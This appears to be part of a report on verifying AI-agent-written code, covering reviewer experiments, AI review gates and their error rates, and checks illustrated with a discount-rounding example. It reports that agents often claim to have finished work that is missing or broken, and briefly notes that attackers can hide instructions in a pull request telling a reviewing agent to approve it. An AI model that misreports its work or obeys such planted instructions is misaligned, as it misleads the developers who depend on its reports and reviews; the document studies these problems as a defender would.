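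Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 developers to review code that included a proposed revision, a small rewrite offered in response to a reviewer's comment. Sites such as GitHub let people accept such revisions with a single click. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the surrounding task was simple or complex, and whether the revision was labeled as coming from a person or an AI.

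Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. They found no statistically supported evidence that the label affected developers' decisions or that complexity mattered more under one label than the other.

The experiment could have missed a small effect of the label. It also tested only the effect of what people believed about the author, so it would not reveal whether agents' mistakes are harder to spot because their code is neater. The result for complexity is more worrying for users of coding agents, because agents' pull requests can be much larger than a one-click revision.

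An older experiment had a different result. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants three small Java programs containing code from GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed code as developers typed. They had worded their requests to Copilot so that it would make typical mistakes. In a zoo management program, for example, the code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers.

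Half the participants were told that Copilot had written the code. They searched more, used Copilot more often, and did better at finding and fixing the faults, but reported a heavier mental workload. Those who had not been told often did not recognise the code as machine-written.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. All the code that the 2024 participants checked contained a fault, so extra suspicion could only help them. The newer experiment also included correct revisions, which a suspicious reviewer could wrongly judge to be faulty. The 2024 participants were mostly students, only eight had used Copilot before, and the experiment compared an AI label with no label. An "AI" label may also arouse less suspicion by 2026, since most developers use AI tools themselves.

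In another experiment, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. As expected, the students accepted the machine-labelled ones slightly less often, though the machine was an automated repair tool from before modern coding agents. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) discuss this experiment in *Plausible Is Not Enough* and call the overall evidence on labels mixed.

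Developers say they judge AI pull requests more strictly than human ones. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about both kinds. Almost 65% reported lower initial trust in AI pull requests, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human one.

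These are people's beliefs about what they do. In the labelling experiment, participants' decisions showed no comparable caution, and on GitHub in 2025, reviewers came to approve agents' pull requests more often than human ones. A developer may intend to be stricter with AI code and still accept it when the change is hard to follow.

### Automation bias and the feeling of understanding

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and to check its work less. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make errors of commission when they accept a wrong suggestion, such as a routine that duplicates one the project already has, and errors of omission when they fail to notice something the system left out, such as a test. Omissions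 are especially easy to miss in a diff because it shows only what changed.

Spinellis thinks AI assistance also removes a natural safeguard. A programmer who doesn't understand a piece of code usually can't change it successfully, so a failed attempt exposes the misunderstanding. But when an agent makes the change and the automated checks pass, a reviewer can merge the code while wrongly believing that they know how it works.

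Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding as well as the code, and people tend to be bad at judging what they understand. One form of this problem is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a sewing machine or a photocopier works until somebody asks them to explain it. A reviewer who has read a clear description of a change could easily overestimate their understanding of the code in the same way. They could test that understanding by trying to explain how the code handles a particular input.

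This account fits the finding that complexity leads people to accept more wrong revisions, but it fits less well with the lack of an effect from the label. If excessive trust in machines were the main cause, developers should have accepted more wrong revisions when the label said "AI", unless their distrust of AI happened to cancel this out. The simpler reading is that people struggling with difficult code rely on whatever ready-made answer they are given, regardless of who wrote it.

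Spinellis also argues that junior programmers are at greater risk, because people with little skill in a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. This is an inference from general psychology, and the evidence on automation bias also comes from other fields, so neither point is based on measurements of code review.

### Developers who were slower but felt faster

The best-known evidence that developers misjudge AI tools concerns how the tools affect their speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with early-2025 Claude models.

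Becker and colleagues found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The trial shows that experience alone may not correct a mistaken belief about an AI tool. The developers knew their projects well and had just finished the work, yet they misjudged both the direction and the size of the tool's effect on their speed. The trial did not measure how many errors they caught, but someone who can't tell whether a tool saved time may also have trouble telling whether they reviewed its output carefully enough.

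The slowdown result applies to early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published an update in February 2026. Negative figures mean tasks took less time with AI.

| Group and period | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original trial, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
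| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include a slowdown. Missing developers and tasks are a bigger problem than statistical noise. Many developers had become unwilling to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

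Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks to the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, so it was unclear how many hours to count for either. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 and that the true gain is likely larger than its estimates, but it describes the data as only very weak evidence of how much larger.

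A more recent estimate, from July 2026, avoids the trial's problems by making a stronger assumption. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The models rely on the assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is in doubt when some code is plausible but wrong. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree.

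### An AI reviewer can be too lenient or too strict

Agents produce code faster than people can review it, so many teams have an AI model review each change first. The AI reviewer acts as a gate if the project blocks the changes it rejects.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) shows how one small model was first too lenient and then too strict. The change it reviewed was meant to check that a value was either true or false. In simplified form, the check looked like this:

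```python
if value not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError("expected True or False")
```

Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 passes the check although it isn't a true-or-false value. The reviewer was Llama-8B, a model far smaller than the ones commercial agents use. It was given only the request and the change, and it accepted the change in all five votes.

The researchers then added automatically generated warnings that this kind of check can behave surprisingly with 0 and 1, that the change edited a test file, and that the relevant tests had not run. With these warnings, all five votes went against the change, which was the right answer. But similar warnings also appeared on correct changes, and under the same conditions the model rejected 75.5% of acceptable ones, so this one example makes the warnings look more successful than they were.

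### Three models at three levels of effort

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested much stronger reviewers on the 90 agent-written Django changes whose SWE-ABS verdicts they rechecked. By the corrected labels, 55 changes were wrong and 35 were correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (from most to least expensive) each reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

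The reviewer received the original issue and a copy of Django with the change applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix, the strengthened tests or any message from the agent that wrote the code. Its instructions were to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, though it could also comment on style.

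| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
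| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Every model did better at high effort than at low, and for Opus the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong changes that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had caught at low effort. Opus caught 11 more wrong changes at medium effort than at low, at an extra cost of $0.41 each. Going from medium to high caught one more, for an extra $2.30.

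In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus produced no reasoning before its verdict, and it accepted the change every time. Six of those 18 changes were wrong. A reviewer that accepts every change never rejects correct code, so the low false rejection rate at this setting somewhat overstates how well Opus judged the changes.

Across all settings, the models accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that made the change wrong. For Opus at high effort, this happened in 14 of 25 cases. A developer who reads the comments on an approved change might catch errors in it despite the approval. How much reading this would take is unclear, because the researchers didn't count the concerns raised in accepted reviews of correct changes.

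Of 232 rejections, 216 included something a developer could check, either a concrete input and its result or a command the reviewer had run and its output. Of the 27 false rejections, 18 pointed to a real fault that the official Django fix also had, and only one was based on a defect that didn't occur. Claude models classified the comments, and no person checked the classifications.

Opus also remembered many of the official fixes from its training. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced every line of the fix that it couldn't have copied from the issue's text, when given only that text. Opus at high effort did worse on the issues whose fixes it fully remembered, accepting 57% of the wrong changes, compared with 31% on the others. It may have compared each change with the fix it remembered and overlooked small differences, or those issues may have been harder to review.

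Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that uses an AI reviewer as a gate, and another of the three authors belongs to the same project. The finding that no setting makes a strong gate does not obviously promote the product, although the paper does recommend such gates as a complement to tests. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper, which the authors then reviewed. They released most of the data. They published their hypotheses and planned analyses for Opus before running its main reviews, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

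### When the test asks for more than the request did

The 45% may be too harsh on the reviewers, because 32 of the 55 wrong changes are the disputed ones mentioned earlier. An AI model judged that these might not break any requirement in the issue. Where the model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour, Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one wrong change out of six.

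If all 32 disputed changes were acceptable, Opus at high effort would have accepted eight of the remaining 23 wrong changes, which would lower its false acceptance rate to 35%. But the 15 disputed changes it rejected would count as false rejections. With the original two, it would have wrongly rejected 17 of 67 correct changes, or 25%.

| Opus 5.5 | Original count: wrong accepted | Original count: correct rejected | If the 32 were acceptable: wrong accepted | If the 32 were acceptable: correct rejected |
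|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low effort | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 13 of 23 (57%) | 10 of 67 (15%) |
| High effort | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 17 of 67 (25%) |

On this reading, the extra effort caught five more wrong changes but rejected seven more good ones. That would suggest high effort makes AI reviewers stricter more than it makes them better at telling wrong changes from good ones. With only 23 wrong changes left, Shen and colleagues also could no longer show at their chosen threshold that high effort beat low effort in any model.

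The truth is probably somewhere between the two counts, and somebody would have to read the issues and decide case by case.

### How much wrong code gets through the gate

The experiment deliberately used a higher share of wrong changes than a normal workload contains, well over half. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates the reason with a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A typical sample of 100 would contain only two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Including more wrong changes gives a steadier estimate, but the results must then be adjusted to the share of wrong changes a team actually receives.

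As before, let *w* be the share of incoming changes that are wrong, *f* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The share of accepted changes that are still wrong is

$$\frac{wf}{wf + (1-w)(1-r)}$$

Shen and colleagues set *w* to 16.7%, the share of test-passing Django changes that the strengthened tests reject. Out of 1,000 changes, 167 would then be wrong and 833 correct. Opus at high effort would accept 76 of the wrong changes (45.5%) and 785 of the correct ones (94.3%). Of the 861 changes it accepted, 8.8% would be wrong.

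| Reviewer, for 1,000 changes | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Share of accepted changes still wrong | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 167 | 0 | 16.7% | $0 |
| Opus 5.5, low | 112 | 48 | 12.5% | $44 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 79 | 48 | 9.1% | $95 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 76 | 48 | 8.8% | $120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 82 | 71 | 9.7% | $47 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 85 | 95 | 10.3% | $8 |

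The gate cuts the share of wrong code roughly in half, from about one change in six to one in 11. At 12 cents a review, that is good value as long as nobody treats approval as proof that a change is correct. Haiku at high effort comes close to that reduction for less than a tenth of the price, but it rejects about twice as many correct changes, which somebody has to spend time sorting out. It also returned two verdicts that the program couldn't read.

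The 8.8% estimate is rough. The sample had only 55 wrong changes, so Opus's actual rate of false acceptance could plausibly be from 33% to 58%, which would put the share still wrong between 6.5% and 11%. The false rejection rate is even less certain, at roughly 2% to 19%, because it is based on two rejections out of 35.

The calculation also combines a 16.7% figure based on the original SWE-ABS verdicts with reviewer error rates based on the corrected labels. By the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 33 of 60 wrong changes and rejected 5 of 30 correct ones. At those rates, 11.7% of the changes it accepts would be wrong.

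The result also depends heavily on how often the coding agent is wrong. If half of its changes are wrong, about a third of those accepted by Opus at high effort will still be wrong. If only 5% are wrong, the figure falls to about 2.5%, but about two out of three rejections will be mistaken. Out of 1,000 changes, the gate would stop 27 of the 50 wrong ones and 54 of the 950 correct ones. Developers who kept finding nothing wrong with rejected changes might start overriding the gate.

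This assumes that the reviewer's error rates stay the same as the writing agent improves. If obvious errors disappear faster than hidden ones, as in the earlier invented example, the gate will let through a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Adding a second reviewer or a repair step

Two reviewers would be much better than one if their mistakes were unrelated. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same change about 13 times:

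$$55 \times \frac{26}{55} \times \frac{28}{55} \approx 13$$

Opus and Haiku both accepted 21 of the wrong changes. Haiku rejected only five wrong changes that Opus had accepted, so adding it would lower the false acceptance rate from 47% to 38%. If the two models' errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 24%. Adding Haiku may still be worthwhile at less than a cent per review, but blocking every change that either model rejected would also raise false rejections from two to between four and six.

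Shen and colleagues found that whether a wrong change was caught depended far more on the change itself than on the model or effort setting used to review it. Some wrong changes are hard for all three models, which come from the same company and may miss the same kinds of errors. Running the same model again seems to help even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on every one, although with so small a sample, its verdicts could still differ in up to about 16% of cases.

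Teams often send a rejected change back to an agent for repair instead of discarding it. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test of a fully automated process on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote the code, a second commented on it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate problems, but the process didn't change the average score by a statistically significant amount and could make correct code worse.

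The gate figures suggest that such a repair step would help more when more of the incoming changes are wrong. When 16.7% are wrong, Opus at high effort sends back 91 wrong changes and 48 correct ones per 1,000. If the repairing agent fixes 40% of the wrong changes it receives and breaks 20% of the correct ones, it fixes 36 and breaks about 10. When 5% are wrong, Opus sends back 27 wrong changes and 54 correct ones, and the same agent fixes about 11 and breaks about 11, so the repair step brings no net gain. An agent that could leave correct code alone when a reviewer objected to it would avoid this breakage.

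## Verification habits: what developers check and what each check catches

Few developers rely on an AI reviewer alone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. To review agent-written code, 63% compared the output with the requirements, 56% read the diff, 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

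About half of these developers (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. Half sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Although 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

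Developers who read code carefully also weren't clearly more careful about an agent's actions. Of those who said they read most or all of an agent's code carefully, 61% often let some kind of action through without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, many of which were completed suspiciously fast.

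In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 239 practitioners trusted AI pull requests less than human ones, blocked them more readily, and reported different reasons for approving them. The most common reason for approving human work was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%), but only 23.8% gave that reason for AI work. The most common reason for approving AI work was the reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases (55.2%, compared with 28.5% for human work). Yet more of them ran or inspected tests on AI work (65.0%) than on human work (52.1%). Tests can expose faults even though passing them doesn't prove the code is correct, especially when the agent wrote them. Reviewers' own reasoning is not clearly safer, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand code they have just read.

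Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked the same people whether they would accept eight types of change from a human and from an AI, once the changes had passed automated checks. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Without further explanation, 52.3% would probably accept a human's refactoring, but only 19.7% would probably accept an AI's. This gap is an upper bound on the effect of authorship, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about explanations from a human.

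Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging, but 58% said they understood the intent of such code and not every detail.

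### A two-line rewrite with a missing cent

An invented refactoring shows what the different checks can find. An online shop divides each order's discount among the items, so that it knows how much to refund if a customer returns one. All amounts are in whole cents, and `//` divides and rounds down:

```python
def split_discount(discount, prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    shares, price_so_far, given = [], 0, 0
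    for price in prices:
        price_so_far += price
        due = discount * price_so_far // total
        shares.append(due - given)
        given = due
    return shares
```

A developer asks an agent to simplify the function without changing its results. The agent writes:

```python
def split_discount(discount, prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return [round(discount * price / total) for price in prices]
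```

The project has one test, which both versions pass:

```python
assert split_discount(300, [1000, 2000]) == [100, 200]
```

The new version is shorter and easier to read, but it rounds each item's share of the discount separately. For a $1 discount on three $5 items, the old version returns 33, 33 and 34 cents, while the new one returns 33 cents for each item, a total of 99. If the customer sends everything back, the shop refunds one cent more than it received.

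### Checks that take minutes

The easiest precaution is to keep each change small. If a rewritten function arrives on its own, the reviewer can compare it with the old version. If it arrives among forty changed files, the reviewer may notice only that the function got shorter. Small changes make most faults easier to find, including work that nobody requested. But even a two-line change can be wrong, and small changes can hide a design problem that is visible only across several of them.

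*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare, 60% said oversized pull requests had become more common since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 13% said less common. Only 18% had used size limits or seen them used, but by a rough calculation three in five of those people ranked them among the two most helpful strategies. The most popular of the 14 strategies was to expect developers to review their own work before submitting it. Newman and colleagues warn that these ratings don't show that the strategies work. The experiment in which developers accepted more wrong revisions in complex code indirectly supports keeping changes small, but it didn't test splitting a change up.

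Comparing the work report with the session's log is nearly as quick. For example, an agent may report that all tests pass and the results are unchanged, when the log shows a successful test run but no command that compared old and new results. The second claim is then unsupported. This check catches false accounts of the work, and the detector described earlier automates it fairly well. The check can't find a fault that the agent neither noticed nor mentioned.

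The developer might then run the program and place a test order for two items. The discounts look right, because rounding each share separately almost never loses a cent with only two items. Running a program is a good way to find crashes, missing features and obviously wrong results, such as Vendetect's empty output. It misses cases the developer doesn't try and errors they wouldn't recognise.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of scientists who program. The scientists described running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. Their confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they described. It depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

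For a few cents, a second model can read the new function, try its own inputs and perhaps detect the rounding. It can catch faults in the code's logic and conflicts with the request, but in the Django experiment even the best setting accepted 45% of wrong changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) recommends requiring agreement among several independent reviewing agents, possibly using different models. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. The agent that wrote the code is the least independent reviewer, because it may repeat its own misreading.

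### Checks that need a second answer

Since this change is meant to preserve the old results, the old function can supply the right answers. A short program can make up orders at random and compare the two versions:

```python
for _ in range(1000):
    prices = [random.randint(1, 10_000) for _ in range(3)]
    discount = random.randint(1, sum(prices))
    assert new(discount, prices) == old(discount, prices)
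```

Comparing the old and new functions on random three-item orders would almost certainly reveal a difference within a few orders, because the two disagree on about three-quarters of them. Comparison with an old version is good at catching damage to existing behaviour, but a difference doesn't show which version is better. When a $1 discount is split between items costing $20 and $10, the old function gives shares of 66 and 34 cents and the new one gives 67 and 33. The new split is closer to the exact proportions, but it still breaks the instruction to leave the results unchanged.

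Random inputs are useful even without an old version to compare against, if the developer can state a rule that every answer must obey. Here, the shares must add up to the discount. The new function breaks this rule in about a quarter of random three-item orders, so the chance that 20 such orders all miss the fault is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. A generator that made only two-item orders would almost never find it.

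A function can also satisfy a rule and still be wrong, for example by giving the whole discount to the first item. Neither program above creates an order in which every item is free. Even if the generator produced such an order, both versions of the function would divide by zero and crash, so comparing them would not show that the old behaviour was wrong.

For a new feature, someone has to work out the correct results from the request. A colleague who hasn't seen the agent's code might write a test requiring the shares of three $5 items to add up to 100 cents. Tests written independently can catch wrong logic and misread requests, but they miss cases the writer didn't think of. Models wrote better tests in a fresh conversation than after seeing faulty code, though even the tests from fresh conversations missed most faults. For a bug fix, the new test should fail on the old code and pass on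 the new. Reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues requested this kind of evidence, among others.

Developers can also check their tests by deliberately breaking the code, which is called mutation testing. Changing `//` to `/` in the old function makes it return fractions of a cent, but the project's only test still passes because the division in that test comes out even. A test with three $5 items would catch both this deliberate error and the agent's real one.

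Mutation testing, which deliberately alters code to see whether the tests fail, reveals gaps in the tests but doesn't show whether the agent's change is right. It can also waste time, since some alterations don't affect the program's behaviour and no test could catch them. The best evidence for it comes from SWE-ABS, where planted faults helped to build tests that rejected one in five changes that had passed the original tests. The result doesn't show how much of this was due to the planted faults and how much to the other steps.

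### Checks that can take hours

A reviewer can rewrite the core of a change without looking at the agent's version. For the discount, they would have to decide who gets the leftover cent, which the request never mentioned. Rewriting exposes faulty logic and hidden choices, and shows whether the reviewer understands the problem. It misses an error if the reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 20.5% said they reimplemented or partly rewrote difficult logic in AI pull requests, compared with 11.1% for human ones. The survey didn't measure whether this caught more errors.

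A machine-checked proof covers every possible input. A person or an agent states a rule in a formal language and writes a proof, and a program checks each step. For the old function, let *D* be the discount, *P<sub>i</sub>* the total price of the first *i* items, and *u<sub>i</sub>* the discount given out by that point:

$$u_i = \left\lfloor \frac{D P_i}{P_n} \right\rfloor, \qquad u_0 = 0$$

The brackets mean rounding down. Each item's share is *u<sub>i</sub>* − *u<sub>i−1</sub>*, so when the shares are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel:

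$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-u_{i-1}) = u_n-u_0 = \left\lfloor \frac{D P_n}{P_n} \right\rfloor = D$$

The rule can't be proved for the agent's version, because it is false for three $5 items. The proof for the old version also requires the total price *P<sub>n</sub>* to be above zero, which draws attention to the crash on free orders that the comparison missed.

A proof shows only that the code follows the rule somebody wrote down. The function that gives the whole discount to the first item would also satisfy this rule. If the proof is about a mathematical description of the code, that description must also match the program customers use.

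### Matching the checks to the harm

The times below are guesses for this small function. An agent could do some of the work, but a person would still have to make sure it checked the right thing.

| Check | Rough time | Finds the missing cent? | Evidence that the check helps |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Keep the change small | None | Only if someone reads closely | Indirect, from an experiment on complexity |
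| Compare the report with the log | 2 min | No, but exposes an unsupported claim | Measured for an automated detector |
| Run the program | 5 min | Only with three or more items | Individual cases |
| Ask a second model | 5 min | Perhaps | Measured on Django changes |
| Compare with the old version | 15 min | Yes | Individual cases, including Bun |
| Try random inputs against a rule | 20 min | Yes, with three or more items | Mostly advice |
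| Write independent tests | 30 min | If they include an uneven split | Measured with small or older models |
| Break the code to test the tests | 30 min | Shows that the tests would miss it | Measured as part of SWE-ABS |
| Rewrite the core | 1 hour | Probably | Advice |
| Prove the rule | Several hours | Yes | Certain for the stated rule, but unmeasured in everyday work |

How far down this list to go depends on what an error would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the change is wrong, *s* the share of such errors that a check catches, *H* the harm if one gets through and *C* the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worth doing if

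$$p \times s \times H > C$$

Suppose *p*, the chance that the code is wrong, is 10%, and a check that catches half of the errors takes half an hour of a developer's time, which costs $50. If the function only feeds an internal sales chart and a mistake would cost $50 to fix, the check saves $2.50 on average, which is less than it costs. If the function controls refunds and a mistake would leave accounts unbalanced and cost $20,000 to fix, the check saves $1,000 on average.

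If that check finds no errors, the chance of an error falls to about 5.3%. A second check that caught half of the remaining errors would still be worth about $530, but one that caught only the same errors as the first would be worth nothing. Using two different kinds of check is therefore usually better than repeating the same one.

Several writers recommend reviewing riskier changes more closely. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani recommends basing the amount of review on how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, database structure and interfaces shared between programs should go to an engineer who owns that area. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes tools that show the risk of each part of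 a change, because all parts of generated code look equally reliable. The framework came from design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 people, which did not test whether such tools catch more errors.

How closely developers check agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the risk. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had stronger safeguards elsewhere or more requests to handle, but the result is not evidence that higher stakes lead to closer checks of an agent's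 actions.

### Must somebody read all the code?

Monperrus argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, such as finding defects and spreading knowledge of the project. Monperrus considers it a dead end to have people read all the code that agents write, because the queue grows with the agents' output and tired reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM goes further and forbids human review of code in its instructions to agents. In contrast, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project require human review of every pull request.

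The surveys support part of Monperrus's complaint. If half of developers sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, a rule that people must review everything gives less assurance than it seems to. Teams can also stop following such a rule without ever deciding to drop it. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers showing that merges without any review rose 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. He notes that Faros sells products in this market.

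The case that agents are ready to take over is weaker. Monperrus offers no new experiment and relies partly on agents' scores on SWE-bench, which measure how well they repair code, not review it. In the later Django experiment, strong AI reviewers still missed many wrong changes, but there were no human reviewers, who might have missed more. To settle this part of the dispute, researchers would need to give people and agents the same changes and count false acceptances and false rejections. Agents also carry a specific risk, which Monperrus acknowledges. An attacker can hide instructions in a pull request telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and no complete defence exists.

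People also read code to learn how a system works. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues hesitated to automate review because it was their main way of following what was happening in the product. In the survey, 43% agreed that code review had become less valuable for this purpose and 38% disagreed, a gap too small to show which view is more common. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that people can't delegate their understanding to AI, and that they need it to own the software. Ewerlöf allows three exceptions: proofs of concept, personal software and cyberattacks, where someone other than the attacker bears the risk.

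Osmani used to advise developers to review every line that an AI generates. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) instead argues that a careful human reading of every line is only one way to review a change, and not always the best, but that each change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it.

This seems right for changes with a clear definition of the correct result. Testing the discount function on a thousand random orders gives better evidence than one careful reading. Such tests can't settle a question such as whether disconnecting a data source should clear a value, because somebody has to choose the answer. That person can decide from a plan or a demonstration, without reading every line of code. Tests are less reliable for catching security flaws and poor maintainability, since a program can produce all the right results and still have either.

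### Who answers for the change?

LeadDev asked its survey respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. With so little agreement, a team that stops requiring human approval needs to decide beforehand who is accountable.

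Naming an owner for an AI pull request may not be enough to satisfy reviewers. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them stop reviewing an AI pull request, twice the share for human ones. Before starting a review, 33.9% wanted a statement that the submitter could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for human work. The share who wanted a named maintenance owner was nearly the same for both. These reviewers seem to want someone who understands the change well enough to deal with it when it fails. For the discount function, that person would need to know the rounding rule, what the tests cover and how to restore the old version, but wouldn't need to have written or read every line.

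Gill says most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes ship without human review, and that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill gives no figures on whether this works, and CodeRabbit has an interest in promoting automated review. To adopt this policy, most companies would also have to start collecting the data, since only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations tracked defects that reached production.
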